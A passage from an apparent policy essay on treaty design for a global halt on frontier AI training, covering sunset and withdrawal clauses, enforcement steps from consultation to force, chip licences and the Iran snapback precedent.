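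Delay also helps those who want to resume. Finke acknowledges that a compute cap alone would not stop AI from improving. If efficiency triples each year, as an older estimate has it, a training run at 10^24 FLOP would in five years match one that needs about 2.4 × 10^26 today. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would match one that needs almost 8 × 10^27. The cap would slow research somewhat, since researchers test their ideas on large models. Even so, without restrictions on research or a cap that falls over time, much of the danger might arrive before the parties had settled the conditions.

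Developers would also start preparing before the limits expired. Companies have planned to build the largest data centres in as little as 12 months, and the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months. A company that expected the limits to lapse would therefore sign contracts for power and chips at least a year ahead. It would then have an expensive, idle data centre and a strong reason to oppose an extension. Finke notes that the end date would give everyone with an interest in the outcome a set time to lobby.

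Suppose a country could devote 10^27 FLOP to one training run when the halt began, and doubled its stock of chips every year. Five years later it could devote 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 32,000 times a ceiling of 10^24. If the limits ended overnight, its developers could go straight to a run of that size and skip the intermediate sizes at which they might have noticed a problem. Finke envisages gradual increases once the parties have agreed on conditions, but a lapse would bypass that process. If the ceiling instead rose no more than tenfold a year, developers would need about four and a half years to reach 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP.

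Scher and colleagues oppose short terms. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would rather plan for a long halt that leaders can shorten. If the halt lapsed by default, leaders who found after five years that they needed ten would have to persuade every holdout again.

A treaty could keep Finke's five-year schedule but reverse the default, so that the limits continued while the parties argued. Basic conditions for relaxing the limits, written into the treaty at the start, would apply until the parties agreed on better ones. Neither side could then get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

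The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for an initial 25 years, after which its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not give them the option of letting it lapse, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty with this default, because they could no longer end the limits by waiting. Those that did sign would have more reason to use the withdrawal clause.

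### A sunset in national law

Many legislators would be more willing to vote for a temporary limit than a permanent one. An expiry date also makes them reconsider powers that a government could abuse, such as the power to question researchers about their work. But a legislature can fail to renew a law for reasons unrelated to its merits, including a crowded calendar or a dispute over another bill.

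The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired after ten years. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but Congress never sent him one. Opponents could end the ban by blocking an extension, even without enough votes to repeal it.

Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting a training cap, and that their decisions are independent. The cap has a 34% chance of surviving if it lapses unless all three renew it, and a 97% chance if it continues unless all three agree to repeal it. In practice their decisions are linked, because one party often controls more than one of them. The true gap would therefore be smaller, but still large enough to determine whether many laws survive.

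A national law can combine a fixed review date with limits that continue if Congress does nothing. Three years is a reasonable first term for a country halting alone, because it ends a year after the two-year deadline for a signed treaty suggested earlier. Five years would be optimistic for a strict cap that no rival had matched. A clause might read:

> **Duration and review**
>
> 1. The training ceiling applies for three years from the day this Act takes effect.
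> 2. Twelve months before that term ends, the Review Panel shall publish a report on whether developers have met the conditions in Schedule 1.
> 3. If the Panel finds that they have, it shall propose a new ceiling no more than ten times the existing one.
> 4. Within 90 days of the report, each house shall vote on whether to keep, raise or end the ceiling.
> 5. If no new law has changed the ceiling by the end of the term, the ceiling continues for one year at a time. The Panel shall report, and each house shall vote, in each of those years.
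> 6. The power to interview researchers ends with each term unless Congress renews it.
> 7. Anyone who contracts for enough computing capacity to exceed the ceiling within a year shall report the contract to the regulator within 14 days.

Schedule 1 would contain the conditions for relaxing the halt, perhaps starting with those that Scher and colleagues suggest. It would apply until Congress replaced it, so a deadlock over the conditions would leave the original ones in place. Under the sixth paragraph, the most intrusive power would instead lapse unless renewed, so that a government would have to keep making the case for it. The seventh would show legislators how much money depended on their vote, though it would not stop companies from preparing for the end of the halt.

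Congress could not fully bind itself to hold these votes, since each house can change its own rules. But it has accepted similar procedures for trade agreements and for closing military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission's list of base closures, once approved by the president, took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within a set period.

Legislators who distrust the regulator might still insist that the ceiling not continue indefinitely without their consent. As a compromise, the ceiling could rise tenfold for each year that Congress fails to act after the first term. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then take two years to reach 10^26. Opponents of the halt would gain something by blocking a vote, but much less than from an immediate lapse, and supporters would have two more chances to restore the limit.

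## Writing the withdrawal clause

A government that cannot end a halt by letting it expire can still withdraw from the treaty. The withdrawal clause determines what reason the government must give, how long the treaty binds it after it gives notice, and what it may keep after it leaves. A long notice period gives the other members time to react to a country that wants to race, but it could also delay a member that wants to leave because a country outside the treaty has begun to build superintelligence.

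### The standard clause and the default law

Most arms control treaties since the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 have used nearly the same withdrawal clause. A member may leave if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The word "decides" lets the leaving country judge its own reasons, so the others can criticise them but not overrule them. The treaties differ mainly in how much notice a member must give.

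| Treaty or proposal | Notice |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months, or longer for a country at war |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year |
| MIRI draft for AI | 12 months |

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. Article 54 lets a country leave if all the parties consent. Without that consent, Article 56 lets it leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. Negotiators who want to forbid withdrawal should therefore say so in the treaty, because a government could otherwise argue that the right was implied.

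Article 60 covers a "material breach", such as a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, a breach by one party lets the other suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other members can do this by unanimous agreement. A single member can also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A secret superintelligence project would surely fit that description, so one country's cheating could release every other member from the halt without any of them withdrawing.

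A country might instead invoke Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. It would have to show that nobody had foreseen the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transformed its remaining obligations. Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify as such a change. This is doubtful, because the drafters of an AI treaty will have foreseen outsiders, and the MIRI draft contains rules about them.

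Both articles can be slow to use. Except in cases of special urgency, a country invoking either one must notify the other parties and wait at least three months. If one of them objects, the parties must look for a settlement, and any of them can demand formal conciliation only after another 12 months. Negotiators can avoid much of this by writing their own rule on breaches, which Article 60 allows. In a halt treaty, that rule could let members penalise a violator while remaining bound by their own training limits.

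### Twelve months or four

Article XV of the MIRI draft combines the standard wording with duties that Scher and colleagues say go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. During the 12-month notice period, the leaving country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run the banned systems. It must either move its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other members could still use force against it as a last resort if it tried to build superintelligence.

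A country that obeyed these rules would also lose the chips that ran existing models for its hospitals and businesses. A government that wanted to race would have little reason to give notice, because the draft allows forcible action whether or not it does. It could instead expel the inspectors and keep its chips. Article XV would still be of some use, because it would make clear that a country leaving with its chips had broken the treaty.

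The United States or China could also give notice of withdrawal and then block inspections of suspected secret sites on its own territory, because these inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, on which both would sit. To close this gap, the treaty would need to remove a withdrawing country's vote on such matters.

Finke recommends four months' notice and would let a departing member keep all its chips. Finke based this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, once far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead, so Finke matched the notice period to the fastest construction so far, which took four months, rather than to the 12 months planned for the fastest gigawatt-scale site. Four months is shorter than most notice periods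 in a sample of 86 international agreements, falling at the 28th percentile.

The four months would be enough only if members detected the site when work began and gave notice immediately. Finke also assumes that members could not reliably prevent or predict an outsider's chip purchases. Good monitoring of chip sales would give them earlier warning and allow a longer notice period.

If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. The naval treaty is weak support because it had a withdrawal clause, which Japan used at the first opportunity. Without a clause, governments would also have to rely on Article 56, under which the right to leave is uncertain and 12 months' notice is required.

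### The same emergency under both clauses

MIRI's clause protects the remaining countries from one that leaves, while Finke's protects a member from an outside threat. Suppose an outsider starts building a data centre for 100,000 H100-class chips on 1 January and finishes in four months. It then trains a banned model using 10^27 FLOP, which takes 116 days if each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second. A member discovers the site on 1 March and gives notice that day. The member already has 100,000 similar chips, which it has been using to run existing models.

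| | Outsider | Member under Finke's clause | Member under MIRI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May start training | No treaty limit | 1 July | 1 March of the next year |
| Has the chips in place | 1 May | Already has them | 1 July of the next year, if it can rebuild in four months |
| Finishes the model | Late August | Late October | Late October of the next year |

Under Finke's clause, the member finishes two months after the outsider. It would need a little over twice as many chips as the outsider to finish at the same time. Under MIRI's clause, it finishes 14 months behind, and only if somebody sells it new chips. A country that expected such an emergency would be unwise to rely on Article XV. It would have to trust the other members to stop the outsider.

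If there is no outsider and the leaver simply wants to race, the remaining members want as much time as possible to respond. They have

notice period + rebuilding time + training time.

With the same 100,000 chips, this comes to almost eight months under Finke's clause and almost 20 under MIRI's. A withdrawing member with a million chips could do the training in under 12 days, cutting the time under Finke's clause to about four and a half months. Other members could give notice too, but they would then be in a race in which everyone had kept their chips.

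Members could also respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty. The London naval treaty of 1930 let a country exceed its limits if new ships built by a power not bound by those limits threatened its security, and the other members could then build in proportion. An AI treaty could similarly let members raise the training ceiling together for a fixed period. They would be developing more dangerous systems, but inspectors would remain in their data centres and the treaty would still be in force when the emergency ended.

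### Withdrawals from nuclear treaties

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the International Atomic Energy Agency caught it doing undeclared work on plutonium. It suspended its notice that June, just before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, it completed its withdrawal, claiming that only one day of the original notice remained.

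NPT members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was lawful. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, describes how officials at treaty conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk to avoid implying either that the country was still a member or that it had left. He adds that China prevented the UN Security Council from acting on the withdrawal until North Korea's first nuclear test, three years later.

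The *Vienna Convention* lets a country revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect, but does not address whether a country can suspend its notice and resume it a decade later. An AI treaty should require a country that suspends its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave. Otherwise, a country could suspend its notice one day before it takes effect and keep the option of leaving with only a day's notice.

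Governments have also tried to make countries that leave a treaty give back what they gained as members. In a 2008 joint paper, the United States and South Korea proposed that a country leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty should return or eliminate nuclear material it had acquired while in the treaty. This is perhaps the closest precedent for MIRI's rule on chips, but it never became binding. In 2009 the Security Council only "encouraged" suppliers to seek such returns.

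Ford attributes the lack of progress partly to countries that want to keep the option of leaving, and partly to others that consider the treaty unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Ford favours deterring almost all withdrawals, but finds it somewhat anomalous to change the terms after countries have joined. An AI treaty would avoid that objection by including its removal duty in the original text.

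The United States has used the standard clause to leave two treaties with Russia. In December 2001 it gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against long-range missiles since 1972. According to Finke, President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered protection against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. The "extraordinary events" were mostly threats from groups and states outside the treaty, so Bush did not need to accuse Russia of cheating. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never entered into force.

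The United States accused Russia of cheating on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations at once. On 18 August, 16 days after the withdrawal took effect, it tested a missile of a kind that the treaty had banned. Engineers must have done much of the work before the withdrawal, and AI developers could use a notice period in the same way.

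### The Mine Ban Treaty in 2025

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 lets a country withdraw on six months' notice, but not while it is at war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). They cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined the treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) counts these as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to produce mines again. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the last withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026 and that the treaty has 162 members left.

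The wartime rule may have encouraged these countries to leave early. If Russia had attacked one of them during its six months' notice, that country would have had to fight the war without mines or break the treaty. A government that thought it might need mines later had good reason to give notice while it was still at peace.

Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw. In a letter to the United Nations in July 2025, it said it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty, and cited the *Vienna Convention*. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, negotiators had considered a temporary wartime exception in 1997 and explicitly ruled it out. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October, one day short of three months after the date of Ukraine's letter, and other countries followed. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty* argues that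 under Article 65 of the convention, these objections should have stopped the suspension from becoming valid.

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) says the members affirmed in December 2025 that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They still count Ukraine as a member. But Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) says multiple sources indicate that Ukraine is producing and using mines. The strict clause kept Ukraine legally bound but apparently did not make it comply.

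A halt treaty that forbade withdrawal in an emergency could have the same two effects. Governments that feared a future AI race might leave while they still could, and a government caught in a race might ignore the treaty. The analogy is imperfect because Ukraine's use of mines does not force any other member to use them, whereas a country that resumed training frontier models would put much more pressure on the rest to follow.

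### What leaving costs

Responsible Statecraft partly blames the 2025 exits on the muted reaction to Lithuania's decision, a year earlier, to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. On this view, Lithuania's neighbours learned that they could leave such a treaty with few political consequences. That may be true, but those neighbours also faced the same threat from Russia and might have left anyway.

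In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt measured how leaving a treaty affects a country's later agreements. Between 1945 and 2010, countries ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally only 572 times. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave, and compared how often the treaty's members and non-members ratified later agreements with that country. In the seven years after an exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the country that left. Non-members showed no similar reaction, although they also knew about the exit.

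Schmidt concludes that leaving an agreement damages a country's relations with the countries it has let down more than it damages its general reputation. The effect was larger for exits that attracted more attention. When a country left a security or economic treaty, the damage also spread to agreements on other subjects. An exit from an AI halt would be prominent and concern both security and the economy, so it would probably do more damage than the average exit.

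Even so, a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would hardly stay in a treaty to keep a few other agreements. The number of members matters more. If only the United States and a few allies had joined, an American exit would damage relations with those allies but might do little harm elsewhere. If almost every country had joined, a country that left would face the reaction of nearly all its trading partners.

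Earlier research cited by Schmidt found that one exit makes others more likely. Of the 572 exits in the data, 350 came after another country had left unilaterally. The first exit may not have caused the later ones, because a common threat can drive out several members, as the threat from Russia did in 2025. But under a halt treaty, the exit would itself create the threat, since a country that resumed development would give its rivals a reason to resume too.

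A member can also profit from threatening to leave. Kwong (2025), in *Bargaining Short of the Bomb*, argues that Iran might threaten to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to seek relief from sanctions, and that the three-month notice period would add to the pressure on the other side to make concessions. If members of an AI treaty rewarded a country for revoking its notice of withdrawal, others would be tempted to give notice too. Kwong advises governments to leave the right to withdraw intact and make membership worth keeping.

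### Off switches, licences and foreign hosts

Scher and colleagues mention three technical ways to make withdrawal harder but include none of them in their draft. If such controls worked, the length of notice would matter much less, because other members could stop a leaver's large training runs at any time.

**Mutual off switches** would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's monitored chip clusters. They would work quickly, but a country leaving the halt could use its own switch against the countries that stayed. A hacker might trigger one, or a government might use its switch first in a crisis for fear of losing its own chips. If each of two switches had a 1% chance a year of wrongful or accidental use, the chance of at least one such event in 20 years would be 33%. A departing country with physical control of its data centres would also have months to look for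 a way to disconnect the switch.

**Chip licences** seem more practical. Manufacturers would build locks into new AI chips, which would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their approval. A mistaken refusal would interrupt work without destroying any equipment. The voting rule would matter because, if five countries all had to approve, any one of them could shut down the others' chips. If approval from any three were enough, a country that left the agreement would need two partners to keep its chips running.

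The weakness of licences is that existing chips would not have the locks. If the world's stock doubled every year, locked chips would make up seven-eighths of it after three years, but the unlocked ones would remain. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also think owners could probably get around remote controls if inspectors did not know where the chips were. Licences would therefore have to come after a search for existing chips, and China would have to put the same locks in the chips it makes.

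**Hosting in third countries** would place important data centres where the host could seize or destroy them if their owner left the treaty. This needs no new technology, but it requires a host that the United States and China both trust and neither could easily intimidate. The host could also change sides or demand payment for its cooperation. Governments would hesitate to send sensitive work abroad, so this option suits shared commercial data centres better than military ones.

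### Whether a hard exit deters joining

Barriers of this kind could keep countries from signing in the first place. Finke also warns that if a treaty leaves a government too little freedom to change its mind, a violation becomes more likely. A government deciding between an easy and a hard exit has to compare two risks. It should prefer the hard exit if

reduction in the chance that a rival leaves × harm if it does > chance of needing to leave oneself × harm from being unable to.

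Suppose a clause that makes leaving harder cuts the rival's chance of exit from 20% to 5%, and the rival's exit would do a government 50 units of harm. The clause then reduces the government's expected harm by 7.5 units. If the government sees a 10% chance that it will need to leave, and being trapped would do it 40 units of harm, the clause also adds 4 units of expected harm, and the government should accept it. At a 20% chance, the clause adds 8 units, and the government should refuse. A government that is unsure of its own future policy may therefore reject a clause it would like to impose on its rival.

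The harm from being unable to withdraw depends on how the treaty deals with outsiders. A country that trusts the other members to stop an outsider from building superintelligence has less need to leave. A government that considers superintelligence almost certain to be catastrophic would not benefit from leaving to build its own. MIRI's clause suits governments that hold this belief, but a government that signed mainly because its rival did would probably want a clause closer to Finke's.

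A country can also use its own law to make leaving harder, without giving foreigners any control over its chips. American presidents left both missile treaties without a vote in Congress. But in 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A similar rule in the law implementing an AI treaty would reassure other members that one election could not easily end American participation. China has no independent legislature that could offer the same reassurance.

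### A sample clause

One possible compromise applies MIRI's terms to ordinary withdrawals and Finke's four months to a confirmed threat from outside:

> **Withdrawal**
>
> 1. A Party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to this Agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. It shall describe those events in a notice to all Parties.
> 2. Withdrawal takes effect 12 months after the notice. A Party that revokes or suspends its notice may withdraw only by giving a new one and serving the full period again.
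> 3. Inspectors shall keep full access during the notice period. The withdrawing Party has no vote on inspections of its territory or on the custody of its chips.
> 4. Before it leaves, the withdrawing Party shall transfer its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to agreed custody or disable them.
> 5. If the technical body finds that a non-Party is building a facility to train above the ceiling, the Parties shall meet within 14 days to agree on a joint response, which may include a temporary increase in the ceiling.
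> 6. If the Parties have not agreed within 30 days of the finding, any Party may withdraw on four months' notice, and paragraph 4 does not apply to it. A Party that helped the non-Party obtain chips may not use this paragraph.
> 7. A breach by one Party does not release the others from the training ceiling. No Party may suspend the ceiling on its own.

The sixth paragraph is the riskiest. It gives frightened members a lawful way out, but a member that wanted to race could block a joint response and then leave with its chips. The ban on helping the outsider would prevent only the crudest abuse. Leaving would also be slower than under Finke's clause, because the finding and the talks could take a month or more before anyone gave notice. In the earlier example, the member would be free to train in August instead of July.

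Negotiators who consider superintelligence too dangerous for anyone to build should delete the sixth paragraph and rely on the joint response. Keeping the paragraph will probably attract more signatories, but one determined outsider could then break up the treaty within six months.

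## Responding to countries that refuse or leave

Members of a halt treaty should respond to a country that refuses to join, or lawfully leaves, mainly on the basis of what it does with its chips. Such a country is not necessarily dangerous, since most countries have too few chips to train a frontier model and some would stay out for reasons unrelated to AI. Members also have to respond quickly, because if a model takes four months to train, a penalty that takes two years to have an effect will come too late to stop it.

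A response can prevent a banned system only if

time to detect the project + time to agree on a response + time for it to work < breakout time.

In the earlier example, a run of 10^27 FLOP took 116 days on 100,000 H100-class chips, or about eight months if the country first had to build the data centre. If the country already had a million chips in place, the same run would take under 12 days, and probably only sabotage or force would stop it in time.

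### Seven steps

The MIRI draft lists the milder measures that members should normally try before sabotage or force, and the ladder in the table adds a separate trigger for each one, which the draft lacks.

| Step | Trigger | Who approves it | What ends it | Likely effect before breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Unexplained chip purchases or a suspicious site | Any one government | A convincing answer or a clean inspection | Clears up misunderstandings within days |
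| Export controls | Refusal to join, or notice of withdrawal | Governments of supplier countries | The country joins and admits inspectors | Strong if it lacks chips, weak if it has them |
| Economic sanctions | Refusal to explain or admit inspectors | Each government under its own law | Inspectors confirm that work has stopped | Little within months, except as a threat made beforehand |
| Asset and visa restrictions | Evidence against particular companies, officials or researchers | Finance and interior ministries | The person or company leaves the project | Slows purchases and recruitment |
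| Appeal to the UN Security Council | Construction or training continues after a formal finding | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | A new resolution, or a date set in the first | Legal authority, unless a permanent member protects the target |
| Sabotage | A banned run is about to start or has started | Heads of government, who inform the other members | Inspectors confirm that the run has stopped | Weeks or months of delay |
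| Force | A banned run is under way and nothing milder can stop it in time | The Security Council, or governments claiming self-defence | The target surrenders or disables its chips | Destroys known sites, at the risk of war |

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI text, would impose export controls from the start. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any country outside the treaty. This is an easy way to stop a country that has barely begun, but it doesn't affect chips the country already owns.

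Sanctions are much slower. The Security Council began imposing them on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept the limits of the nuclear deal until 2015. If sanctions over AI worked ten times as fast, they would still take almost 11 months, and by then even the outsider that had to build its own data centre would have finished. Sanctions are more useful as a deterrent, so members should publish the full list of penalties in advance.

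Members should also be able to skip steps. If they discover a project only when training begins, they will not have time to try each measure in turn.

### Complaints under Article XI

Article XI of the MIRI draft sets out how members raise concerns about each other. The complaining member notifies the other country, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply, and think even five may be too long.

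If the explanation is not good enough, the complainant can ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter and can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action under Article XII.

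The fixed deadlines add up to about six days. In that time, 100,000 H100-class chips could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 50 times the treaty's ceiling, but only 5% of a 10^27 FLOP run.

The schedule would therefore be fast enough if the Executive Council also acted quickly, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decisions. Because the draft requires consensus for a challenge inspection, the United States or China could use up most of the 116 days by asking for more information.

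The earlier version would have made inspections easier to approve. Its Executive Council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a simple majority could order an inspection anywhere. This rule would expose cheating by a great power more reliably but make the great powers less willing to sign. A compromise would keep the smaller Council and let an inspection go ahead unless the Council rejected it within 48 hours. The accused country would not get a vote.

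### Sabotage and force under Article XII

Article XII of the draft allows members to take Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them on credible evidence that any country or group, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and milder measures must come first except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

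The acting country must try to limit harm to civilians, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies its targets and says what would make it stop. It must then stop once any one of three things happens:

- The coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended.
- The target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips.
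- The acting country itself decides that the threat has passed.

Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can penalise a country that acted unnecessarily, disproportionately or against the wrong target.

The published conditions for stopping are valuable because they give the target a reason to comply. The emergency exception is a weakness because almost every case is time-sensitive when a country can build a banned system in four months or less, so a member could usually find grounds to skip diplomacy. It could also act without a vote. If that member were the United States or China, it would then sit on the body that reviewed its conduct.

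The earlier version is also risky because it presumes that anyone who develops AI above the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That would include a company that trained a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission. The proportionality requirement should rule out an airstrike in such a case, but negotiators could remove any doubt by reserving force for much larger training runs.

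### What is left of Article XII without a treaty

If governments never conclude the treaty, each can still adopt Article XII's restraints on force by promising on its own to publish its reasons, spare civilians and stop under stated conditions. But a country that uses force won't have the article's protection from retaliation, because that depends on promises from its rivals. Even if the treaty is in force, it doesn't oblige countries outside it to refrain from retaliating, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent.

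The United Nations Charter binds almost every country and restricts force far more tightly than Article XII does. It prohibits the threat or use of force, and its obligations take priority over those in other treaties. Members of an AI treaty therefore could not simply authorise one another to attack an outsider. The Charter's two main exceptions are force approved by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may have to include pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone so severely and quickly.

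Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. Some read Article 51 literally and require an attack to have started. Others also accept force against an imminent attack, and often cite US Secretary of State Daniel Webster's 1841 test, which requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Training a model is not in itself an armed attack, and a run with three months left would probably not count as an imminent threat under Webster's test. Supporters of pre-emption could reply that the last chance to act comes before training ends, because no defence may work afterwards. But many governments resist that argument because it would also justify attacks on many ordinary weapons programmes.

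Grimal and Pollard (2022) go further than the usual legal view. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, they argue that AI systems with physical bodies should be able to lawfully authorise pre-emptive force against threats that are not imminent, a stance they call "highly provocative".

Past attacks on nuclear sites give the pre-emptive reading little support. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a repost of an essay calling for a worldwide shutdown, thought Israel was right to attack but had broken international law, and knew of no treaty that approves force against a non-member that has not attacked first. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association judged in Just Security's *What You Need to Know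 About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* in 2025 that further strikes on Iran would probably be unlawful.

The Security Council offers a firmer legal basis, because it can authorise sanctions or force against a threat to peace before any attack. If the United States and China had agreed on a halt, they would have a fair chance of getting a resolution against a smaller country. But if the treaty had failed because one of them refused to join, that country could veto any resolution against itself.

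### How snapback worked in the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal found a way around such vetoes. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of it. In return, the Security Council lifted or loosened the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. These limits gave Iran a breakout time of about a year, according to Sogol Edriss Abadi in workshop proceedings supported by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.

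The Security Council normally has to vote to impose sanctions, but under snapback it had to vote to keep them lifted. If one of the six powers that had made the deal with Iran reported a significant violation, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions returned automatically. The reporting country could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

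Only countries still taking part in the deal could use snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but the Security Council's president ruled that it was no longer a participant. Snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025.

Iran kept to the deal at first, but began breaking its limits in 2019. According to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), Iran had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, much closer to weapons grade, by June 2025. That month Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

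Britain, France and Germany offered on 8 August to postpone the snapback of UN sanctions for six months if Iran returned to talks and addressed the most urgent concerns about transparency. They triggered it on 28 August (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’*). The process took 30 days and had to finish before a deadline in October, so they could have waited only three more weeks.

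On 9 September, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on how to restart inspections. The Europeans considered this insufficient, partly because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. Ten days later, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the UN Security Council to continue sanctions relief.

The sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September (EEAS, *Iran*, 2025). They include an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment, asset freezes and travel bans, and they allow countries to seize prohibited goods (Nichols, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*, 2025).

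### What followed in Iran

Snapback worked as a legal device, since three European countries used it to restore sanctions within a month despite opposition from Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council. It did much less to change Iran's behaviour. Iran said it would suspend the new inspection arrangement. The sanctions had little economic effect because American ones had already ended nearly all the business that the deal allowed. Russia and China also called the restoration invalid, which gave them an excuse not to enforce the sanctions.

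Iran had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to deter the Europeans from restoring sanctions. Two days before the sanctions returned, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. A ceasefire began in April, but fighting resumed in July.

In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). They were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November, the Russian magazine *Profil* reported that parliament had registered such bills but not yet passed them. The snapback of UN sanctions may have strengthened the case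 for leaving, but two rounds of bombing surely strengthened it more.

In Iran's case, force came before the renewed UN sanctions, the reverse of the order in Article XII. Davenport warned in August 2025 that other countries might see the sanctions as unjust for this reason and ignore them. The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Davenport cites a report that Israeli intelligence believed Iran could still restart enrichment. The bombing also left inspectors unable to account for the enriched uranium. Iran's experience therefore supports making force a last resort, at least where inspectors still have access that an attack would end.

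### A snapback for AI chips

An AI treaty could use the same reversed vote. Suppose the United States relaxed its chip export controls when China joined. If the technical body then found signs of a banned training run in China, the controls could return after 14 days unless the Executive Council voted to keep them relaxed. The complainant could veto that vote. Fourteen days is 12% of a 116-day run, while the 30-day procedure used for Iran would take up 26%. China would want a similar hold over the United States, perhaps through its own rare earth export controls.

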